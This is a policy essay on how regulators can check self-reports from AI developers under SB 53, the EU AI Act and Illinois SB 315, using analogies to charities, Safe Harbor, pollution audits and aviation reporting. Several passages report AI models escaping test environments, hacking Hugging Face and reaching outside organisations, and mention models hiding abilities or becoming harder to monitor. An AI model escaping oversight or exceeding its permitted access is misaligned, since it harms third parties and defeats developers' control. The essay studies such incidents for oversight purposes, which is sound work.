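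But the Hugging Face hack was an unusually favourable case for disclosure. The victim had its own records of the intrusion and good reason to talk about it, and its chief executive publicly called for compulsory disclosure on 3 August. A company in OpenAI's position would have to assume that the story would come out anyway, and that L, its losses if others exposed the hack first, would be large. OpenAI could also benefit from disclosure because, as a Business Insider writer objected, it could say publicly that its unreleased models were frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

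The timing also raises doubts about relying on companies' goodwill. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's agents had carried out a months-long breakout before the hack. If OpenAI knew about it, an early report might have led other developers to check their own test environments sooner. If it didn't know, a reporting rule would have helped only if it came with a duty to monitor. Anthropic and Meta may have searched their records only after reading OpenAI's news, or they may have already known and waited to disclose. Outsiders can't tell how many other companies had a similar incident and said nothing, so they can't calculate a rate of voluntary reporting from these three disclosures.

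OpenAI's proposed amendment would close part of the gap. It would extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not Anthropic's visa applications, since submitting a form doesn't break through anyone's security. The amendment would also leave out a model that escaped from its test environment but stayed on the developer's network and didn't touch anybody else's data. A company could most easily conceal this kind of escape, because there is no outside victim who could reveal it.

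## What regulators do with the reports

Even an accurate, timely report achieves little unless someone at the agency reads it, checks it and is prepared to act on it. Regulators of charities, personal data and clinical trials have often done none of these things, sometimes for a decade or more. AI regulators began receiving reports only recently, and so far they have mostly responded with questions.

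### Few charity returns get a close look

When a charity files Form 990, IRS computers check that the return is complete. An official studies it only if the agency selects the charity for an examination, in which an agent compares the return with the charity's books. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2014) that the IRS examined 0.81% of charities' returns in 2011 and 0.71% in 2013. The rates were 1.0% for individuals and 1.4% for corporations.

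The rate has since fallen further. IRS Data Books from the early 2020s record a few thousand examinations of exempt organisations a year against well over a million returns, or roughly one in 500. The total for returns includes the postcards filed by the smallest charities, so this rate isn't strictly comparable with the GAO's.

At an examination rate of 0.71%, a charity that worried only about being examined at random would report a costly change only if the fine and other losses were about 140 times the cost of reporting. At a rate of one in 500, they would have to be 500 times the cost. In practice the IRS looks for returns with strange figures, so the risk is higher than these rates for a clumsy cheat and lower for a careful one.

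The GAO counted about 890 full-time staff in the IRS division for exempt organisations in 2010 and about 840 in 2013. If each worked 1,600 hours a year, they had a little over an hour a year for each of the country's million or so charities, and that time also had to cover decisions on new applications. The IRS as a whole lost about a quarter of its workforce in 2025. State officials also supervise charities, but a 2016 survey by the Urban Institute and Columbia Law School found only about 355 full-time staff across all the state offices that responded.

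### Fifteen years of Safe Harbor

The closest precedent for AI frameworks may be Safe Harbor, a personal data scheme that the EU and the United States agreed on in 2000. EU law has long restricted companies from sending Europeans' data to countries without adequate privacy protection, and the United States had no general privacy law. Under Safe Harbor, an American firm wrote to the Commerce Department each year to certify that it followed seven privacy principles, and it made the same promise in its public privacy policy. The department added the firm to an online list, and European companies could then send it data.

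No official examined how the firm handled data, either at the start or at renewal. The firm could check its own compliance. If it broke its promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could sue it for deceiving the public. Similarly, under California's SB 53, a large AI developer writes its own framework and the state can penalise the developer for not following it.

In *The US Safe Harbor: Fact or Fiction?* (2008), Chris Connolly of the consultancy Galexia checked the public list of Safe Harbor members. It had 1,597 entries, but after removing duplicates, defunct firms and lapsed certifications, Connolly counted 1,109 current members. Only 348 of these met even the basic requirement to offer people an independent and affordable way to resolve complaints. Another 206 organisations falsely claimed on their websites to be members. Connolly needed only the list and the firms' websites, which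 were also available to the Commerce Department.

The FTC had not brought any Safe Harbor cases by then. It brought the first in August 2009, against an electronics seller, and in October it announced settlements with six firms that had let their certifications lapse but still claimed to be members. The settlements prohibited further false claims but imposed no fines, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. These seven cases would have covered about 3% of the false claims Connolly had found.

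When Galexia repeated the count in 2013, membership had grown to 3,246 and false claims to 427. The rate had fallen from about one false claim for every five members to about one for every eight, but the number of people misled about a company's status had probably grown.

The FTC brought 39 cases over the life of the scheme, its chair later told the European Commission. Of these, 36 concerned false claims of membership, and only three, against Google, Facebook and Myspace, alleged that a company had broken the privacy principles. An investigator can check a claim of membership in minutes, but finding out what a company does with its data requires access to its internal operations. The FTC also acted against TRUSTe, a firm that certified other companies' privacy practices, for skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised, and TRUSTe paid $200,000.

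Safe Harbor ended for a different reason. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, the Austrian activist Max Schrems complained about Facebook's data transfers, and in October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice declared the scheme invalid. The court objected mainly that American security agencies could override the principles and that Europeans had no effective remedy. It also held that the reliability of a self-certification system depends on "effective detection and supervision mechanisms", though it did not reject self-certification itself.

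European and American officials have replaced the scheme twice, in 2016 and 2023, and both replacements kept yearly self-certification. The 2016 version also required the Commerce Department to look for false claims, as Connolly had done eight years earlier.

### Trial fines that could not begin

The FDA can impose a much larger penalty for missing clinical trial results, but only after it sends the sponsor a formal notice. Under the 2007 law, a fine of up to $10,000 a day starts if the sponsor hasn't corrected the violation within 30 days of that notice. (The figure has since risen with inflation.) The FDA sent its first such notice, to Acceleron Pharma, in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law, so no sponsor could have owed the daily fine before then.

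If the FDA had sent a notice and the sponsor had ignored it for a year, the fine could have reached 335 × $10,000, or about $3.4 million, for one trial. The agency preferred to send a preliminary letter first, and a sponsor that then posted its results faced no further action. This is a sensible way to treat sponsors that forgot, but it also let a sponsor wait for the letter without risking a fine. Most sponsors with overdue trials never got a letter.

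As a funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) can also withhold grants from researchers who don't report trial results. But in 2022 the health department's inspector general found that results were late or missing for 37 of 72 NIH-funded trials, and that the NIH had kept funding the researchers responsible.

### Why agencies do so little

A legislature can require reports at little cost because the companies pay to write them, but it must decide every year whether to pay officials to read them. The IRS's budget shrank after 2010 while the number of charities grew. Close scrutiny can also be politically dangerous for the agency. In 2013 the IRS apologised for singling out conservative groups' applications based on the groups' names, and officials who had been through the resulting investigations had little reason to seek more disputes with non-profits.

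A report's format can make it needlessly slow to read. Until Congress required electronic filing in 2019, many charities sent Form 990 on paper, and the IRS could not easily search those returns for odd patterns. Safe Harbor firms wrote their promises into privacy policies with no set length or structure, so an official who wanted to compare them had to read each one.

Regulators also have to decide what to do about a bad report. Revoking a hospital's tax exemption would punish its patients and donors along with its managers, so the IRS rarely does so. In 1996 Congress gave the agency a milder penalty, a tax on insiders who take excessive benefits from a charity. The EU's AI Office has a similar range of options. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Office can accept a provider's promises to reduce a risk, make them legally binding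 and close the matter, as EU competition officials often do. Without such options, the Office would have to choose between a fine and removing a model that millions of Europeans use at work.

Regulators also depend on the companies they supervise for expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment of how California should carry out SB 53, describes the law as trusting developers because they hold much of the technical knowledge, while letting government bodies verify their claims. Those bodies need some of the same knowledge, and the companies are hiring people who have it. Since working on the study, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, another has moved to Anthropic, and one of the advisers has moved to OpenAI. Three moves are weak evidence, but a state office will find it hard to compete with those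 employers for staff.

### Two complaints against OpenAI

The first public test of SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' safety policies. In February 2026, it accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. This was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main internal safety policy, that rating calls for safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them.

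OpenAI denied this, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company said that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the framework required the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But the company said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

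Several outsiders who read the framework, including the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find it ambiguous. OpenAI seems to have anticipated the dispute in the model's safety report. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI writes in the report's introduction that it is activating the associated safeguards, but concedes on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. The article presents the Midas Project's own case, so it is not neutral, but anyone can check the two passages.

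California would struggle to win a case against OpenAI, because a court would have to decide what the company's framework meant and then whether the model had an ability that OpenAI can't measure directly. OpenAI wrote the framework's ambiguous sentence, ran the tests used in place of direct measurement, and employed the experts who interpreted the results. Gallagher notes that no independent body could have settled the question before the model's release.

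The second complaint, in September, is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It lists risk tiers for four kinds of danger: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in all four categories and assigning it a tier from one to three. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and that none of the three system cards mentioned the tiers.

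OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explains how its practices align with legal requirements. This answers part of the complaint, because GPT-6 Astra was rated "critical" for cyber risk and so had clearly had a cyber assessment, whatever the company calls the levels. The answer is weaker on loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that danger.

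OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. The same framework covers its duties under the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories send their model reports to the AI Office in confidence, so the tiers could be in those reports. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they make under their frameworks. California's attorney general could resolve much of this uncertainty by asking OpenAI for the three sets of assessments and their dates.

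Nobody outside the attorney general's office knows whether that has happened. After the first complaint, a representative told Fortune that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public action against OpenAI over either complaint is known. If the state treated each of the three later releases as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

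Gallagher describes similar disputes about other developers. In February, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When asked about these, Google first pointed to its evaluation of the older model, then said it had done additional tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects the updated mode had been running on the new model all along.

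Anthropic wrote a thinner framework for legal compliance shortly before SB 53 took effect and kept its more detailed policy voluntary, according to Gallagher. An official who checked Anthropic against the thinner framework would probably find that it complied. The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53's lack of prescribed standards as a strength, arguing that AI changes too fast for legislators to choose the right ones. But without prescribed standards, the attorney general can enforce only what each developer chose to promise.

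### Brussels sends questionnaires

The EU's AI Office moved faster. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their heavier duties.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Office asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, including by physically protecting their buildings (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She said it also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use of a model after release, which bears directly on updates.

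The number of companies that had to answer the safety questions is unclear. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) says more than 30 companies received questions and mentions both safety and copyright. Euractiv says that this many received questions about copyright, but that only some developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions. Virkkunen explained that the Office had already been in close contact with others.

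A company can be fined for refusing to answer the Commission's questions, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Christoph puts the fine at up to 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million. Euractiv reports that the Commission would normally send a second request before imposing a fine.

The Office then turned to the summer's escapes, in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models got into three outside organisations. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies. The Commission says its panel of scientific advisers held a special meeting on loss of control that same day. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the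 Office judged the documents insufficient. Officials had therefore read what the companies sent, whereas most charity returns go unread.

The legal basis for these questions is uncertain. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers models still in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its test environment. If the lawyers are right, OpenAI and Anthropic could decline to answer some of the questions, although either might prefer not to start its relationship with a new regulator by refusing.

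*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In three months, the Commission's requests had led to no publicly known evaluation, formal proceeding or fine.

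The questionnaires collect more self-reports. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers say that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example by checking how much computing power a company used or whether its evaluation results are correct.

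### Forty specialists and a stream of releases

Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff before its new powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). At the end of July the Commission announced 38 more people for the Office (McNeil, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, 2026). It had also appointed a panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), who advise the Office but are not its employees.

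Whether 40 specialists are enough depends on what counts as a release. The table assumes ten developers and 1,600 working hours a year per specialist, for a total of 64,000 hours.

| What the unit examines | Number a year | Hours for each |
|---|---|---|
| Major releases, five per developer | 50 | 1,280 |
| Model updates and prompt revisions, 31 per developer | 310 | 206 |
| Every change to models, prompts, filters and tools, 1,000 per developer | 10,000 | 6.4 |

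In 1,280 hours, or nearly ten months of one person's work, an official could read a model report closely, question the developer and repeat some of the tests. That is about a thousand times as long as the IRS could spend on a charity. A regulator supervising ten companies therefore doesn't need to copy the IRS's examination rate, and the charity comparison is too pessimistic on this point.

The figures also overstate the AI Office's capacity to review changes, because the same 40 people must handle incidents, guidance and legal disputes. At 6.4 hours per change, they could read a developer's explanation but not test whether it was true. Christoph calls the Office significantly under-resourced and thinks independent evaluators who could help are even scarcer. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

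In California, neither the Office of Emergency Services nor the attorney general is known to have a team that can test frontier models. Ziosi's study says the state will need to strengthen its system for evaluating them. For now, California would probably have to borrow expertise from universities, non-profits or the federal government to challenge a developer's results.

### What outsiders can't yet judge

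By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for four. Safe Harbor had produced no cases when it was that new. The EU's experience with large online platforms suggests that even a determined regulator would be slow to impose fines. The Digital Services Act began to apply to those platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened its case against X that December. It imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million, on X two years later. Christoph argues that the early investigations still mattered, because platforms that had treated compliance as a formality began to take it seriously.

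The rules needed for stronger action are newer still. The EU's procedures for evaluating models and imposing fines took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The procedures protect confidential information, so an evaluation could be under way without the public knowing.

Some follow-up has happened in private. The European Commission says the AI Office has held technical discussions with providers since 2025 to improve how they assess and reduce risks. A developer may have strengthened a safeguard or repeated a test because an official asked it to, and no document would show it. Prosecutors and competition authorities keep early inquiries secret for good reasons, such as avoiding harm to a company that turns out to have done nothing wrong.

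But private follow-up influences only the companies that know about it. A developer deciding in December 2026 whether to publish an awkward assessment can see that OpenAI left the risk tiers out of three system cards and has paid no known fine. Even if the attorney general has privately warned OpenAI, that developer won't know about it and will still expect to get away with the same omission.

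## Audits, inspections and automatic penalties that make self-reports more reliable

An agency with too few officials to check every report can still change the incentives of the people who write and verify the reports. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, some in randomised field experiments. Randomisation matters because agencies usually inspect firms they already suspect, so simply comparing inspected and uninspected firms can mislead.

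### Auditors who worked for the plants

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires an outside auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure its water and air pollution, and send the results to the state regulator. The state's High Court set up this system in 1996 with some safeguards. The regulator must recertify auditors every two years and can ban one that files a false report. No auditor may serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

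*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) showed that the safeguards achieved little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the price plants paid, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

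The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

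Late in the second year, the engineers also took readings at some of the other plants, which still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of the plants, while the engineers found readings in that range at only 19%. A result just under the limit was presumably less likely to attract the regulator's attention than one over it.

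Across all pollutants, the new arrangements cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned it to than at plants that had hired it. The result therefore can't be explained by more honest auditors signing up for the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, plants with assigned auditors polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings that met the legal standard rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. This pattern fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Honest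 audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Limiting the influence of extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues also tested the four changes only together. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

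They argue that assigning auditors and rechecking their work are effective only together. A plant can still bribe an auditor assigned by a regulator if nobody rechecks the work. If the plant chooses the auditor, the auditor gains by being lenient and getting hired again, even when somebody rechecks the work.

False reporting continued even under the full package. At the plants with assigned auditors, 39% of the reported particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. Nonreporting also continued, with about 30% of the plants in both groups filing no audit in the first year.

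### Income that an employer also reports

A regulator can also check a self-report against information from someone with no reason to help the person reporting. Danish employers, banks and pension funds tell the tax office what they have paid people, while the self-employed mostly report their own earnings. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven and colleagues, 2011), the tax office thoroughly audited a random half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers.

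The auditors found that people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that a third party also reported, and on 37% of the income that only they reported. Because third parties reported 95% of income, the overall evasion rate was about 2%. The other 5% of income accounted for nearly 90% of the evasion.

The title's question matters for any system of self-reports. The split suggests that most Danes declared their wages in full because the tax office already had the figures. A tax office that looked only at the overall rate might conclude instead that Danes are honest and that it could rely on their word.

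Kleven and colleagues randomised the audits but not the type of income. People who choose to run a cash business may differ from people who work for a salary, so third-party reports may not explain the whole gap between 0.3% and 37%. The auditors also probably missed some cash payments, in which case the true rate for self-reported income was higher than 37%.

Most facts about an AI update are like the earnings of the self-employed, in that outsiders can't easily check them. Customers can confirm a release date or a price, but normally only the developer knows which internal tests it ran, what the results were and whether it changed the model afterwards. Accurate reports about what customers can see are therefore weak evidence that a developer is honest about the rest.

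### Random inspections in Norway

Norway's environmental agency directly compared self-reports with inspections. In 2007 it began checking about 2,000 firms that imported goods such as electronics, toys and building products from Asia, to see whether they followed the rules on hazardous substances. The agency randomly chose some firms for a visit and others for a self-audit, using the same form for both. An official filled in the form during a visit, while firms doing a self-audit filled it in themselves and posted it to the agency.

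Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, analysed 114 visits and 420 self-audits from the first three years, which the agency had assigned to firms at random. The agency found violations at 54% of the firms it visited but at only 30% of those that audited themselves. Because the assignment was random, both groups should have had about the same share of violators, so the self-audits missed about 44% of the violators that visits would have found.

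Some firms may have left out violations because they didn't understand the rules, and the study can't distinguish them from firms that lied. The agency also didn't record how serious each violation was, so the self-audits might have missed mostly minor ones. With so few visits, the true gap could plausibly be from 14 to 34 percentage points.

Surprisingly, 30% of the firms still sent the agency evidence against themselves. A regulator can use such reports if it knows roughly how much they leave out, which it can learn from a small random sample of visits. If 300 of 1,000 self-audits showed a violation, the Norwegian results imply that visits to the same firms would have found about 540 violators.

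Audits also improved later compliance. The agency found violations at 41% of firms it had not audited the year before and at 26% of firms it had audited. Visits reduced later violations by about 28 percentage points and self-audits by about 12. Filling in the form seems to have helped by itself, perhaps because it required someone at the firm to read the rules.

Threats of more audits had much less effect. Before the programme began, the agency wrote to a random group of firms that it would audit more often, but these firms broke the rules about as often as the others. Telle suggests this is because the agency usually starts with a warning, so a firm could wait to comply until the agency caught it. In the condition for reporting, a higher chance of discovery p adds little if the penalty F for a first offence is close to zero. Letters to Danish taxpayers had an effect, but Telle calls it surprisingly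 small for letters announcing a 50% or even 100% chance of an audit to some people.

### Cleaner air on the days that count

A firm can prepare for an inspection if it knows the date. The EPA uses readings from more than 1,200 sites to decide whether US counties meet national air standards. Many of the sites measure airborne particles only every sixth day, and the EPA publishes the schedule before the year begins.

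*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around sites that were monitored one day in six. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. The gap grew to more than 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared after a period of good air.

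Weather doesn't follow a six-day schedule, so it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for the gap. The gap did not appear around sites that measured every day, and it disappeared when the EPA retired a monitor on the six-day schedule.

Local governments may have helped to create it. They can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less or postpone other polluting activities, and in 346 cities and metropolitan areas they were 10% more likely to do so on a monitored day. A county that breaks the standard faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads, so its officials also benefit from clean readings. The study doesn't show which factories cut back, and the satellite measured the whole column of air at about 10:30 a.m., not the air people breathe at ground level.

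Some local governments may have used a cruder method, skipping measurements when they expected bad air. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tests for this using public air-quality alerts, which show what the officials themselves were forecasting.

The EPA had a financial reason to accept the risk. By its own older estimates, a site cost about $21,000 a year with measurements every sixth day and $41,000 with daily measurements, a difference of about $12 million a year across 600 sites. The agency could also have measured just as often but on randomly chosen days, but it considered this too expensive to administer.

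An AI regulator could more easily test without a published schedule, because it can query a public model on any day through an ordinary customer account. A developer would find it hard to prepare for a test that looked like normal use. This doesn't work for models used only inside the company, which an examiner can reach only with the company's cooperation.

### Losing a status without anyone deciding

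Audits and inspections need staff, but an automatic penalty needs hardly any. A US charity loses its tax exemption if it misses three returns in a row. This rule has removed hundreds of thousands of organisations from the register without an official having to open a case. By contrast, the FDA's fines for unreported trial results start only after an official sends a notice.

Under the rule, charities can no longer ignore the filing duty and expect the IRS to do nothing, and donors get a register with fewer defunct organisations on it. Unlike a flat fine, the penalty sensibly falls hardest on charities that depend on deductible gifts, while a defunct club loses nothing.

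But the penalty doesn't depend on harm. A food bank whose volunteer treasurer forgot the returns loses its status, while a fraudulent charity that files a plausible return every year keeps it. By law, the IRS cannot make an exception, even for a charity with a good excuse, and charities cannot challenge an automatic revocation through the special court procedure available for other revocations. To get the status back, a charity has to apply again and pay the fee.

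Since 2014 the IRS has softened this penalty for small organisations. An organisation that loses its status for the first time can usually have it restored as if it had never lapsed, provided it applies within 15 months. This repairs most of the damage for a charity that notices in time, but tiny volunteer-run groups, which are the most likely to forget a return, may also be the slowest to notice.

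Automatic penalties work only for facts that a computer can check, such as whether a return arrived by the due date. They would suit missed deadlines for AI reports, but not disputes about whether an update was "substantial", because somebody has to examine the update first.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to renew their disclosure statements every year for the state's register of AI companies. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, but it isn't automatic, because the state emergency agency must first give notice and hold a hearing. A full year's penalty would be $365,000, or 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company the rule covers. The law also bans operating a model without a statement, which matters far more than the penalty if the state is prepared to enforce it.

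### Immunity for pilots who report mistakes

Regulators can also make honest reporting less risky. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and barely missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots.

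The FAA responded in 1975 with a system for reporting such near misses, and the next year it handed the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports. NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes phone the person who sent it, and remove the names. They send that person a slip that proves the date of the report.

The slip protects the person who reported a mistake if the FAA hears about it from another source. The agency can still record a violation, but it won't fine the person or suspend their licence if they reported within ten days. The mistake must have been inadvertent and not involved a crime or an accident, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation in the previous five years. FAA rules also bar the agency from using the reports themselves as evidence, except in cases of accidents and crimes.

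This immunity lowers R, the cost of reporting, in the incentive condition. It also gives people a reason to report even when they expect the FAA to find out, because they face the full penalty if they stay silent. The immunity would be worth little if the FAA never punished anyone, so it works best alongside enforcement.

People have sent in about two million reports, which suggests that they trust NASA with them. No experiment shows how many accidents the system has prevented. Researchers also can't use the reports to measure how common a mistake is, because they don't know how many people made it and didn't report it.

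Illinois has copied only part of this for AI. It exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which makes them harder for a plaintiff's lawyer or a rival to get. But SB 315 doesn't guarantee a lower penalty for a developer that reports its own violation. Immunity on NASA's terms would cover an honest mistake, such as xAI accidentally putting old instructions back into Grok's prompt, but not a company's decision to knowingly skip a test.

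### Employees who report their employer

When a company hides a change, its employees may be the only people who can reveal it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed about 17% of those that came to light. In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that rewards help.

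SB 315 protects whistleblowers but does not reward them. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Each director and officer must see the disclosures every quarter, except any that accuse that person.

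The main weakness is the Act's definition of a covered employee, which includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who edits the system prompt and knows that nobody retested the model might not qualify, but could still rely on Illinois's general whistleblower law, which the Act leaves in place.

California's law takes much the same approach. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), employees in California can sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, whereas SB 315 does not let individuals sue. Connecticut has adopted similar protections, but New York's RAISE Act contains none, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence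 Safety Measures Act* (2026).

A whistleblower can reveal only what somebody at the company knows. If an update has given a model a dangerous ability that nobody has tested for, legal protection for whistleblowers won't reveal it.

### Who will audit the AI developers

Illinois will require yearly audits from 1 January 2028, and California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The table compares the Illinois requirement with the two systems in Gujarat.

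| | Gujarat, ordinary audits | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| How the fee works | Negotiated | Flat, with an accuracy bonus in the second year | Negotiated, but not dependent on the result |
| Who rechecks the work | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings | Nobody, under the Act |
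| What the auditor checks | Pollution against legal limits | Pollution against legal limits | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework |

Illinois has rules to keep auditors independent of developers. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment, or the amount, depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety and must list its staff's conflicts of interest in the report.

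These rules remove the crudest incentive, but auditors can still hope to be hired again, which was the incentive that mattered in Gujarat. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $500,000 a year from one developer and expects to keep the work for five years. A critical report that loses the client costs the auditor $2.5 million, even if its fee for that report was fixed. The Act doesn't limit how many years an auditor may serve the same developer. It also doesn't expressly stop the auditor from selling the developer other services, although a strict reading of "financial interest" might.

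The comparison with Gujarat may still be too pessimistic. Gujarat's plants bought cheap reports that hardly anyone read, whereas an AI developer has to publish the audit, with redactions, and the lead auditor has to sign it. A lenient auditor therefore risks its reputation if a scandal follows. But that risk didn't stop Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, from approving Enron's misleading accounts, and the scandal destroyed both companies.

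After that scandal, Congress let American companies keep choosing and paying their auditors but created a board to inspect the auditors' work and fine them. SB 315 has no equivalent, and its penalties fall on developers, so an auditor that overlooks a violation faces no fine or ban under it. The state could also struggle to check an auditor's work, because the developer sends it only the redacted report. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full report, although the Act's confidentiality rules account for the possibility that officials might have it. Developers may also require auditors to work on their premises and forbid them to take notes or copies, which would leave a later investigator with less to examine.

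Outside Illinois, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit frontier developers, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

The audit's scope is as important as the auditor's independence. In Gujarat, an auditor compared a measurement with a state limit, whereas the auditor in Illinois will mostly compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own promises. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that nobody can meaningfully audit a promise such as "we may also solicit external expert input". An accurate audit could therefore give a clean result to a developer with a weak framework and a bad one to a rival that promised more.

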